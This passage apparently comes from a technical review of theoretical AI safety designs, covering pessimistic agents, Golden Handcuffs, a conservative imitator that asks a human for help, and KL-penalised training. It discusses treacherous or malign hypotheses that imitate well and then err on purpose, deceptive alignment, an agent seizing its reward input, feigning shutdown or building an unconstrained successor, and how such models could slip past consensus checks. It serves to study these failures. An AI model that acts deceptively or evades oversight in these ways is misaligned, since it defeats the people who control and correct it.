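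The agent must be extremely pessimistic. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the failure probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻⁸. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor makes every choice. This could raise the weight of μ close to 1, but it does not change the ratio between the weights of μ_E and μ. Under a prior like the universal one, an event that adds 100 bits to the description of the world still requires 1 − β to be about 10⁻³².

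A related result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided that such actions are easy enough to recognize. The agent can still behave quite differently from the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent learns to favour heads, whatever the value of β. An observer who watches long enough is certain to become 99% confident that the choices are not those of a fair coin.

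The observer becoming more than 99% confident is also a simple event that has never happened before. If the agent's class of models covers it, the two theorems together imply that, for β close to 1, the action that pushes the observer's confidence past 99% will almost always be one of the mentor's. The agent brings the tally close to the threshold, and an innocent flip by the mentor then crosses it. The theorems therefore protect against a real catastrophe only if the mentor would not cause it, either when acting alone or from any situation the agent might have led them into.

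### What pessimism might cost

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a cautious agent could outperform people. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any regularity that its observations support with more than 99% confidence, and they think people overlook such regularities very often.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism could deter an agent from seizing control of its own reward. BoMAI needs a prior that leads it to favour a benign hypothesis about reward, whereas a pessimistic agent only needs to keep the hypothesis that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are among those it considers plausible. That hypothesis predicts little reward from taking over the keyboard the operators use to enter it, and the agent judges each action by its worst plausible outcome. Cohen and Hutter add that they have not settled the matter, and that reassuring arguments need more rigour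 than worrying ones.

In the online summary, Cohen doubts that the agent would be useful if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. A more pessimistic agent observes more before it begins to act, and it might never become much better than a human. Cohen expects a practical version to replace exact Bayesian reasoning and planning with current machine learning, which might ruin the safety results. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett in 2003, in which planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good.

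### Golden Handcuffs

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed a design called Golden Handcuffs, in which the agent's caution comes from ordinary expected values, without a separate worst-case rule. The true environment gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses include worlds in which the reward can drop to −L, where L is very large. An agent that has long received good rewards has little to gain from a new scheme, since reward cannot exceed 1, and much to lose if the scheme leads to −L.

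The agent has an optimizing policy and a set of trusted mentors. The optimizing policy is AIXI's, with the enlarged range of rewards and an infinite discounted horizon. At each step the agent calculates V*, the highest expected value any policy could achieve under its universal mixture, scaled so that a reward of r at every step has value r. If V* is −1 or lower, a mentor takes control. True rewards are never negative, so a value of −1 indicates only that the mixture gives noticeable weight, relative to L, to disaster.

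Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, a mentor begins a stretch of control with probability t^(−1/3), and the stretch lasts ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the chance of a new stretch at the millionth step is 1%, and the stretch lasts about 230 steps. At the trillionth step, the chance is 0.01%, and the stretch lasts about 460 steps. The share of time spent on this kind of exploration slowly falls to zero.

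Regret is the shortfall of the agent's value against that of the best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of squared shortfalls over the first T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) ln T, so the average over time approaches zero. This is a notable advance for such a general class of environments, since the pessimistic agent's performance result holds only in the limit. As with that agent, both values are measured from the history that has actually occurred, so regret does not count the harm from a trap the agent has already entered, and avoiding traps is left to the safety theorem.

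### A measure of novelty

The agent has to treat some moments as novel, although in a trivial sense every moment is new. Ebtekar and Cohen use "stopping complexity" for this. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) credits the idea to Vovk and Pavlovic and explains it with the example of a driver who must be told which exit to take from a long road. The exit's number takes more bits to state the further away the exit is. "The first exit after the first bridge" is a short instruction however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver cannot know which exit that is until after passing it.

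The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end. If a simple event E has just happened for the first time, the short program "halt when E first happens" does this, so the stopping complexity is at most about K(E), the Kolmogorov complexity of E. For the n-th occurrence, the program must also specify n, which takes roughly log n more bits.

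Moments of low stopping complexity must be rare in a long history. Andreev and colleagues show, for one version of the measure, that fewer than 2ⁿ points along any sequence can have a complexity below n, because each program can halt at only one of them. For example, fewer than 1,024 moments can have a complexity below 10 bits, however long the history becomes. The agent can therefore act on most steps of a long history.

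### Why a simple event triggers the override

Some programs in the universal mixture have two parts. One part simulates an ordinary world that fits the history so far. The other reads the same history and checks whether E has happened. Once it has, the combined program outputs a reward of −L at every later step. Joining the parts takes a fixed number of bits, so the combined program has a prior weight of roughly 2^(−K(E)) times that of the ordinary world. Good rewards before E do not reduce this ratio.

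Let q be the probability that the mixture gives to −L for ever, at the moment E happens. In the best case all other worlds give a reward of 1, so the value is at most

(1 − q) · 1 + q · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q

This is −1 or lower if q is at least 2/(L + 1). A large enough L therefore turns even a tiny suspicion into an override. The agent applies the same calculation to each action it considers, so the optimizing policy will not choose an action that completes E. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if

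L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the optimizing policy never triggers E until a mentor has done so. If a mentor does trigger it, the agent does not carry on regardless, because the same low value leaves a mentor in charge. After many occurrences E stops being a novelty. With L a million times larger than this minimum, E must happen several thousand times before the optimizing policy can be the one to bring it about.

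Unlike the pessimistic agent's theorem, this one holds on every history, not just with high probability, and its proof never refers to the true environment. The safety result therefore doesn't depend on realizability, although the agent's competence does. It does require the mixture to give the imaginary worlds enough weight and the agent to compute V* exactly.

### How large L has to be

If K(E) + C = 100, then L is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a disaster probability of only 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough to make the agent hand control to a mentor.

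Ebtekar and Cohen also limit how often this can happen. The expected number of steps on which V* is −1 or lower is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. Each time the mixture gives some probability to a negative reward and none arrives, the hypotheses that predicted it lose weight. The total of such false alarms, each counted by its probability and discounted by its distance in the future, cannot exceed ln(1/w)/(1 − γ). A single override uses up at least 1/L of this budget. With γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the budget is 100 × 693, or about 69,000, and the bound on overrides comes to about 9 × 10³⁴ steps. An agent that took a billion steps per second would need almost 3 × 10¹⁸ years to take that many.

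This figure is an upper bound, reached only if the mixture's suspicion was barely over the threshold at nearly every override, so that each one used up the least possible amount of the budget. Overrides may be far rarer, but a designer cannot learn from the theorem whether the agent will act on its own within a day or only after trillions of years. The regret bound doesn't help either, because one of its terms is proportional to L². With these numbers and a single mentor, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about step 10¹⁹¹.

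The value of 100 is charitable, because 100 bits is less than 13 bytes and a program that recognizes a catastrophe in a stream of camera images would surely be longer. If the program were 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, L would be about 10³⁰¹⁰. Avoiding actions that lead to catastrophe later, as well as those that cause it immediately, would require an even longer program, because it would have to contain a model of how the world responds.

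The constant C covers the overhead of joining programs and depends on the universal machine that defines the prior. No one has calculated it for any machine, and every 10 bits of error in it change L by a factor of about 1,000. C is harmless in an asymptotic theorem because it does not depend on E or on the length of the history. But a designer has to enter a number for L, and knowing that a sufficient one exists does not help them choose it. There is also no general method for calculating K(E). A designer could guess an upper limit on it, and guessing too high would preserve safety but make the agent defer more.

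### Whether a network has anything like this prior

In both designs, the prior includes a hypothesis for every simple way the future could break with the past, and each hypothesis keeps its share of the weight until the break it predicts is due. The pessimistic agent keeps these hypotheses in a set and plans for the worst case, while Golden Handcuffs multiplies their small weights by a large L. Without these hypotheses in the prior, neither agent would have a reason to be cautious.

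Ordinary training does not put such hypotheses into a network. Suppose a network predicts rewards and has seen only rewards between 0 and 1. On every training example, giving less probability to negative rewards lowers the loss a little further. Because the same weights process familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the network is likely to give negative rewards low probability on unfamiliar inputs too. Gradient descent does not preserve the alternative hypotheses as Bayesian updating does.

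The large L makes the approximation problem from the first section much worse. If a network's forecast is within total variation distance ε of the ideal mixture's, its estimate of a plan's value can be off by up to (L + 1)ε. With L = 10³⁰, keeping that error below 1 requires ε to be below about 10⁻³⁰. A network with errors of an ordinary size would call the mentor either all the time or never.

A designer could choose a modest L instead. With L = 999, the override requires a disaster probability of 0.002, which a network could represent and testers could check. The theorem would then cover only events with K(E) + C of at most about 10 bits, and there may be no such events. Even where the theorem doesn't apply, the designer could still penalize possible disaster heavily in the agent's estimate of value and let a trusted policy take over when that estimate turns bad. Success would depend on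 whether the network's estimated probability of disaster rises in unfamiliar situations.

Ebtekar and Cohen are more hopeful. They cite recent work suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction well, and argue that, if so, it may be feasible to adapt existing machine-learning methods to their design. They also note that other researchers have already trained networks to be pessimistic in a different setting. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish everything the theorem requires. A network may favour simple explanations and still settle on one of them, for example that rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Caution comes from considering less probable alternatives, and a preference for simplicity does not by itself make the network keep considering them.

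A network might also generate the alternative world-models as needed instead of storing them. Cohen imagines replacing the minimum over world-models with an adversary, a second system that receives the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the plan. If the plan is to press the red button for the first time, the adversary should easily find the model "the button ruins everything". The guarantee would then depend on the quality of the search, since a dangerous plan would look safe if the adversary missed the models that predict harm. The adversary also needs a rule for what counts as simple, because otherwise it could find a model against any plan.

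Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a research field of its own. Plaut writes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied this widely in standard settings such as image classification, but less in settings where systems act as agents, which pose the greatest safety risks.

### The limits that remain even in theory

Like AIXI, Golden Handcuffs is uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the 2020 approach of limiting time and memory could defend against events that a program can recognize quickly, but that the resulting algorithm would still be very slow. They have not tested the design, and they say experiments are needed to determine whether any setting of L gives an acceptable balance of safety and performance.

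A more basic difficulty is that the agent also avoids benign novelty, because it has no information about whether a new event is good or bad. If E is "the agent has proved a theorem that no mentor could prove", a large L prevents the optimizing policy from being the first to prove one. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this rules out some superhuman results. More capable or more adventurous mentors would widen the range of permitted events, but someone would then have to establish that these mentors are safe, and Ebtekar and Cohen suggest formal verification for this. A mentor may also take over partway through something that another policy began, as in the coin-flipping example, so each mentor must be trusted even in situations it would not have created.

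The last limitation Ebtekar and Cohen discuss is that the optimizing policy plans as if no mentor will ever interrupt it. They compare this to an older proposal for a shutdown button, in which the agent acts as if no one will ever press the button and so has no reason to guard it. Such an agent might learn that people will scrap it if the button doesn't work. It would then have a reason to act as if it had shut down when someone presses the button, and since this would reduce its reward, it might try to gain power to avoid the situation. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their override to be more robust because the agent's value estimate triggers it. They concede, though, that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent could be unable to stop the new one.

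## An imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree

An agent that only imitates has no reward to seize. It tries to choose each action with the same probability as a trusted human, the demonstrator, so it is dangerous only where it misjudges the demonstrator or where the demonstrator is dangerous. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022) defines an idealized Bayesian agent of this kind. The agent keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator, and when the leading models disagree, it may let the demonstrator decide.

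Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the environment restarts after each episode, so the damage from a mistake doesn't carry over to the next one. Cohen and colleagues allow no restarts, even during training. Their imitator learns while it acts, and its training never formally ends.

### One step of the imitator

Each hypothesis is a demonstrator model π, which gives a probability to every action after any history h. The imitator updates its posterior only on actions that the demonstrator chose, because its own choices carry no information about the demonstrator. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps the n-th model in its top set if

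w(πₙ | h) ≥ α · ( w(π₁ | h) + … + w(πₙ | h) )

where α is a small number that the designer chooses. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose an assistant has drafted an email for its employer and must either send it or hold it. Three models of the employer remain.

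| Demonstrator model | Posterior | Probability of sending | Probability of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With α = 0.1, model 2 stays in the top set because 0.25 is more than a tenth of 0.95, and model 3 is excluded because 0.05 is less than a tenth of 1. The lowest probabilities among models 1 and 2 are 0.60 for sending and 0.10 for holding. The assistant therefore sends the email with probability 0.60, holds it with probability 0.10, and asks with probability 0.30. With α = 0.01, model 3 stays as well. The lowest probabilities are then 0.05 for sending and 0.10 for holding, so the assistant asks with probability 0.85.

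Suppose α is 0.1 and the assistant asks the employer, who decides to hold the email. Bayes' rule multiplies the three models' weights by 0.10, 0.40 and 0.95. After rescaling, the weights are 0.32, 0.46 and 0.22, so this one answer brings model 3 back into the top set.

Taking the minimum secures something that low training loss cannot, a bound on the ratio between the imitator's probabilities and the demonstrator's. If the true model is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking adds θ times the demonstrator's own probability. For every action a, the total is therefore

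P(a, with the imitator in charge) ≤ (1 + θ) · P(a, with the demonstrator in charge)

If model 2 is true, the email goes out with probability 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.78, which is 1.3 times 0.60. An action that the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

Cohen and colleagues ran the algorithm on a small invented problem. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² (about half a million) possible models of her. A client quits on seeing strong evidence that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 contained a request from a client. No client quit in any of 20 runs.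 In one run, after 1,000 steps, the probability of a certain recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the models in the top set, so the imitator made it unaided with probability 0.11.

### The two theorems and their condition

All the results assume realizability, which means that the model class includes the true demonstrator model with prior weight w > 0. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the class of programs that run in time proportional to the length of their input, with prior weights based on program length. With this class, the imitator is computable, unlike AIXI, but still far too slow to run.

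The first theorem limits how often the imitator asks. Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t and |A| the number of possible actions. Then the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The cube arises because a general result about Bayesian prediction limits the sum of squared disagreements on observed data, and the imitator observes the demonstrator only with probability θₜ, which adds the third factor. A finite sum of cubes means questions become rare, though they may never stop. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would sum to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion.

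Safety depends on the true model staying in the top set. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. A designer therefore needs to set α well below w, and must estimate w to do so. Cohen and colleagues recommend a gap of "a few orders of magnitude", but they have no general method for estimating w.

The second main theorem concerns unlikely events. It requires the environment and the demonstrator to be "fair", which means that they respond in the same way to an action whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. Let B be an event that is settled within the first t steps, p its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout, and E the event that the true model is always in the top set. Writing z for t²s/(27p), the probability that B and E both occur under the imitator is at most

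t²s / ( ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3)) )³

The total probability of B is at most this figure plus α/w, where the α/w term accounts for the possibility that the true model drops out. The bound approaches zero as p does, but only about as fast as an inverse power of log(1/p).

This is a weak guarantee. An inequality in the proof implies that the joint probability stays below q if p is below q · exp(−(t²s/q)^(1/3)). With two actions, w = 0.01, α = 0.0001, 1,000 steps and q = 1%, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵, and this condition requires p to be below roughly 10 to the power of minus 34 million. In effect, the theorem covers only events that the demonstrator would never cause. The bound on questions is also loose. If all the models in the travel-agent problem have equal prior weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, whereas the imitator asked 487 questions.

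The weakness comes partly from compounding, since the ratio between the two probabilities of a history can grow by a factor of 1 + θₜ at every step, and an unlikely event might be one in which the imitator keeps asking for much longer than usual. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w disappointing and do not know whether it can be improved. They suggest starting with a long run of demonstrator choices, which would usually raise the true model's weight before the imitator takes over. This works quickly if many wrong models err early, but slowly if each errs at a different time.

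By a related theorem, the KL divergence of the imitator's whole history from the demonstrator's, given E, grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the divergence per step approaches zero. This divergence averages over what the imitator does, rather than what the demonstrator did as in ordinary training, so it is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to something the demonstrator would never do.

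### Malign hypotheses in the universal prior

Cohen announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Inner misalignment can arise in Bayesian predictors as well as trained networks, because a predictor's hypotheses can contain agents with goals. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter restate an argument that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made in 2016. The universal prior gives weight to programs that simulate whole worlds, some of which may contain intelligent beings. These beings might realize that a predictor could be using their world as a hypothesis, and they could then broadcast data in the hope of matching what the predictor observes. If they succeed, their world gains posterior weight, and they can broadcast an error when they choose to serve their own ends, such as one that leads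 people to build an AI that works for them.

Such a hypothesis resembles "High until noon", except that an adversary chooses the time. The forum discussion calls such hypotheses "malign" or "treacherous". If the true model is in the top set when a malign hypothesis changes its prediction, the two disagree, so the minimum for the harmful action is low and the imitator is likely to ask for help. The demonstrator's answer then reduces the malign hypothesis's weight.

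Koen Holtman, a commenter, showed how this protection depends on α. Suppose there are ten billion models with equal prior weights and α is 10⁻⁴. The top set then holds only 10,000 models, and the true one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If all the others imitate perfectly until they turn at the same moment, the imitator will follow them without asking for help. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, all ten billion stay in the top set, and the true model can block the turn.

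Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", objected that Cohen had avoided the problem by assuming that the learned model was a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that Bayesian updating represents the training process here, and the hypotheses it selects are the learned models. One of them could be an optimizer with the wrong goal, and the algorithm limits the damage it can do. Hubinger withdrew the objection, though he still thought that most of the danger comes from how gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

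### How many questions the imitator must ask

Christiano raised a difficulty that applies even if the demonstrator is deterministic. Suppose there are N hypotheses, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On all but one of the decisions, a single bad hypothesis errs, a different one each time, while the rest predict correctly. On the remaining decision, all the bad hypotheses agree on the same catastrophic action, so a majority vote would choose it. Nobody knows in advance which decision this is, so the imitator has to ask every time one hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which takes about N questions. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, N is one divided by the prior weight of the correct hypothesis.

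By comparison, if half of the remaining hypotheses erred on each decision, ten questions would be enough to reduce a thousand hypotheses to one. Christiano thought that a correct model of a human would have a prior weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, so asking a number of questions inversely proportional to that weight is infeasible. Cohen pointed out that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, since some bad hypotheses will already have been eliminated, but he accepted the conclusion and added that his own bound is worse.

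His main reply was that real data would not look like this at first. He argued that if the first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted something else, so this single observation would eliminate all of those. The number of questions would then grow with the logarithm of 1/w. The imitator would face treacherous models, which can predict correctly but err on purpose, only after this phase, when the relevant figure would be the weight of the true model relative to theirs. Christiano replied that most of the argument depends on this step, so it needs its own theorem.

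Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm that makes the two phases explicit. It assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. The designer knows a lower bound δ on the prior weight of the truth and an upper bound ε on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses. The designer discards every hypothesis whose prior weight is below δ. At each round, let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1, respectively.

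- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or no surviving hypothesis predicts 1, the algorithm outputs 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or no surviving hypothesis predicts 0, it outputs 1.
- Otherwise it asks.

When the lead is larger than ε, the malign hypotheses are too light to have produced it. The output is therefore what the benign hypotheses alone would have chosen, which Kosoy assumes to be safe. As long as the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a question arises only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This phase takes about log(1/ε) questions. Afterwards each answer removes at least one hypothesis. The surviving weight is now about ε and each hypothesis weighs at least δ, so at most about ε/δ questions remain. The total is of the order of

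log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁹, this comes to about 20 questions in the first phase and at most about 1,000 in the second.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for a deterministic demonstrator. For a demonstrator who chooses at random, he expected the second term to become (ε/δ)², because a malign hypothesis could then do harm through small, hard-to-detect shifts in probability. Cohen also doubted that the extension would be routine, because probabilities of error can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, which cannot happen when each is either 0 or 1.

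### Whether ε/δ is enormous

Christiano gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean over 10³⁰ questions. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, the ratio gets that large if the true model is just 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. If the models are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion, and he saw no reason to expect the two lengths to be that close.

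Cohen's best guess was that the difference goes the other way. A treacherous model has to compute the truth to imitate it and also determine when to turn, so the part that computes the truth should be a shorter program by itself. Christiano answered that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole. For example, a short program that prints every possible book eventually prints books far longer than itself. Similarly, a treacherous model might contain a short procedure for working out a model of the human, while the honest hypothesis includes that model in full. Christiano added that if the procedure could always be turned into an honest hypothesis, designers could use the shortest model that fits the data, and inner misalignment would need no further solution. Cohen said this was in fact his main view, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

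Abram Demski's May 2021 post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* supports Christiano on this point. If the data describe people who pursue goals, any good hypothesis already contains the machinery for goals and planning, and a malign one can reuse it with little added length. Inserting a short piece of code might turn any hypothesis into a treacherous variant. Demski argues that nobody can show that malign hypotheses are longer, which a safety argument from simplicity would have to do, but he doesn't claim to know that they are shorter.

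A hypothesis about the world must specify both how the world works and where in it the data come from. Kosoy called the second part the "bridge rules", and she came to agree with Christiano that the simulated beings could compress it a great deal by aiming for places where a prediction matters. As a remedy, she proposed a two-stage prior that draws a simple hypothesis and then passes its output through a large random machine. This leaves so much room for bridge rules that compressing them brings no advantage. Christiano was wary of any attempt to write down the right prior, because an attacker needs only one gap that the designers overlooked. Kosoy thought that most gaps would not help an attacker, since a flaw in the prior would tend to change ε and δ in similar ways.

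Cohen and Hutter later argued that the beings get no such advantage. A hypothesis in which beings broadcast data from some important and exploitable world must describe the beings, the kind of world they look for, and where in it the data come from. An honest hypothesis can leave out the beings and specify directly that the data come from an important and exploitable world. It predicts the same observations without the deliberate errors, and Cohen and Hutter think it is much simpler. This is a good reason to expect an honest rival for each malign hypothesis of this type. But it doesn't give a value for ε/δ, because ε is the combined weight of all malign hypotheses, and a great many slightly longer ones could still outweigh a single honest one. Nobody in the exchange calculated ε or δ for an actual prior.

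Cohen expected many malign hypotheses to err at the same especially valuable moments, so that one question to the demonstrator would rule out many at once. They would all benefit if the demonstrator ran out of patience, but none would gain by getting itself ruled out to bring that about. Christiano replied that the imitator is almost certain to ask when all of them err together, so a competent model would choose a moment when fewer others do. If there are a billion such models and the designers can ask fewer than a billion questions, some of the models will be able to err without being caught.

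### When asking is itself dangerous

Even if the number of questions is manageable, some may come at the wrong time. Demski considered this the decisive objection to all designs that act only on consensus. A malign hypothesis in the top set cannot make the imitator take a harmful action, but it can force a question by disagreeing. A self-driving car might then ask for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. The hypothesis could also force a question when the demonstrator is likely to answer badly, or when asking has harmful effects.

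The theorem on unlikely events excludes such cases because it assumes a fair environment, which responds only to the action, so asking a question takes no time and has no effect on the world. This assumption fails wherever the delay in waiting for a human to answer matters. Christiano had the same worry about many aligned systems all stopping to ask at once.

Developers cannot avoid the problem by training the imitator in a safe place until its questions end. A program can imitate the demonstrator perfectly until some unrelated calculation finishes, and no computable function of the program's length limits how long that takes. Even Kosoy's algorithm, which limits the total number of questions, sets no such limit on when the last one comes, so someone has to be available to answer for as long as the imitator is in use.

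Demski also doubted that imitation makes realizability easy. In the announcement, Cohen argued that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models, so it doesn't have to contain its own world, as AIXI does. Demski answered that the class would have to include an exact copy of the demonstrator's behaviour, since otherwise a worse hypothesis that predicted well by chance could push the best approximation out of the top set. Even 100 neurons with ten relevant settings each would allow 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Cohen and colleagues themselves call realizability infeasible in many contexts. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough if it gave the same bad events a low probability, but they have not proved this.

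### A trained network keeps only one hypothesis

All of these designs need competing hypotheses to compare. Gradient descent yields one set of weights, and both Christiano and Hubinger compared it to picking the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. Hubinger stressed that a local search, which improves one candidate by small steps, finds whichever well-behaved model is easiest to reach. If that model is malign, the honest one still exists among the possible settings of the weights, but nothing computes its prediction, so the disagreement goes undetected. Christiano expected efficient learning algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time. Adding Kosoy's safeguard could then multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ.

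Kosoy did not accept a sharp division between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. She expected any effective learning method to approximate Bayesian inference under some rich prior. She also suggested several ways to recover more than one hypothesis.

- Developers could train many networks from different random starting weights, or add noise to gradient descent, and check how well the resulting networks agree.
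- They could estimate confidence from a neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation that treats a very wide network as a probability distribution over functions.
- For each prediction, they could train a second network to predict the opposite. If it fits the past data almost as quickly, or with weights almost as small, the data have not settled the question.
- They could train a predictor on a vast range of artificial environments, rewarding it for accurate predictions and for abstaining when the evidence is ambiguous.

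Hubinger replied to the first suggestion that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and more so as they get larger. Demski made the same point about safety, arguing that if one run of a method produces a malign network, the other runs probably do too, and the networks will then agree on the same mistakes. Researchers have tested how much such ensembles disagree in unfamiliar situations.

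Hubinger objected to the last suggestion, arguing that a deceptive predictor could behave well in every artificial environment while it waited for a sign that it was in the real world. For example, it could wait until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody knows its factors, so no trainer could show them to it as a test. Kosoy replied that the predictor can't tell the real world from the artificial environments if the real world is a typical draw from the range of artificial environments. Hubinger accepted this but questioned whether the assumption is practical, since any system with access to internet text could work out a great deal about its situation. This is again a disagreement about realizability, which the original theorems also assume.

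Vladimir Mikulik asked whether the leading models might make the same errors, and Cohen conceded that the networks in an ensemble could. "I only claim to solve the inner alignment problem in theory," he wrote, meaning for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

The rule is easy to apply to networks, and it requires less of them than the theorem does. Because the imitator uses the lowest probability that any member of the set gives an action, one member that gives a harmful action almost no chance is enough to stop the imitator from taking it unaided. The set therefore needs no perfect model of the demonstrator, as long as on every history that arises, at least one member predicts that the demonstrator would not take the harmful action. No known theorem guarantees this for separately trained networks.

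### The argument that advanced imitators are probably safe

Cohen and Hutter also give an argument for the safety of imitation that doesn't depend on a top set or on asking questions. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitator is likely to imitate well, so it very probably would not do this. They conclude that anyone who claims otherwise must carefully justify every step of the story, and they reply to six such stories, including Christiano's.

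In one of the stories, an imitator might continue a text in which a superintelligent AI takes over the world, and so act out the plot. Cohen and Hutter answer that the human author it imitates doesn't know how to take over the world, so the steps in the text would succeed in the fiction but fail in reality.

The scenario closest to inner misalignment is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Part of a network has its own goal, imitates well during training so that gradient descent doesn't change it, and acts on the goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that the original paper discusses agents trained by reward and claims only that this might happen. They give two reasons to doubt that it would happen in an imitator. First, training gives the hidden agent no reason to think its world lasts beyond the current calculation, since its choices have only ever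 mattered for their effect on one prediction. Second, during training the hidden agent only approves the output of whatever part of the network models the human. "A rock could do that," they write, so gradient descent should replace the agent with something simpler or use its weights for something more useful.

Both reasons are claims about what gradient descent tends to produce, and Cohen and Hutter argue for them without experiments. Their main argument also assumes that the imitator performs well in every situation that matters. An imitator could match closely on average and still produce the few bad outputs that a takeover would require. Demski makes this objection to predictors in general. Rare errors do little harm if they fall at random, but errors from a malign hypothesis would be placed deliberately. The theorems about the conservative imitator address this problem by using rival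 hypotheses, whereas the informal argument assumes that the imitator is advanced enough to avoid it.

The conclusion is also limited to human extinction after a total loss of control, and does not rule out harms that a person might do. It applies only to a system trained solely to predict human actions, which excludes current language-model agents because their developers also train them on reward.

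## A failure predicted by theory and tested on a language model

When developers train a predictor to earn reward, many penalize it for moving far from its original predictions, hoping that it won't do anything a human wouldn't do. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024; conference version 2025), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proved that this penalty can offer little protection if the predictor is an idealized Bayesian imitator. They also trained a language model under a limit of this kind and found part of the same failure.

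### The KL penalty

The penalty is a KL divergence, averaged over the choices the policy makes during training. Suppose a base model plays a teacher in a written conversation and leaves its reply empty with probability 0.01. The KL divergence of a new policy π from the base policy π₀ for this choice is the sum of π · ln(π/π₀) over the two possibilities, empty and not empty.

| New probability of an empty reply | KL divergence from the base, in nats |
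|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 1.00 | 4.61 |

The last figure is ln(1/0.01). In general, a policy that always does something the base does with probability q has a divergence of ln(1/q). Under a limit of 10 nats, a policy can therefore always do something the base does in only one run out of 22,000, and under a limit of 20 nats, something it does in one run out of 485 million. The measure is attractive for safety because a policy that even occasionally does something the base would never do has an infinite divergence, so any finite limit rules out such a policy.

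The usual training objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the score from a learned reward model and λ the strength of the penalty. Reward models contain errors, and a policy that maximizes the score alone may exploit them. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers applied such penalties to dialogue agents well before large language models became popular. The intuition is that the starting model has a style worth staying close to. That starting model is most often one already tuned to follow instructions, whereas Cohen and colleagues consider a base that only predicts.

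The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ )

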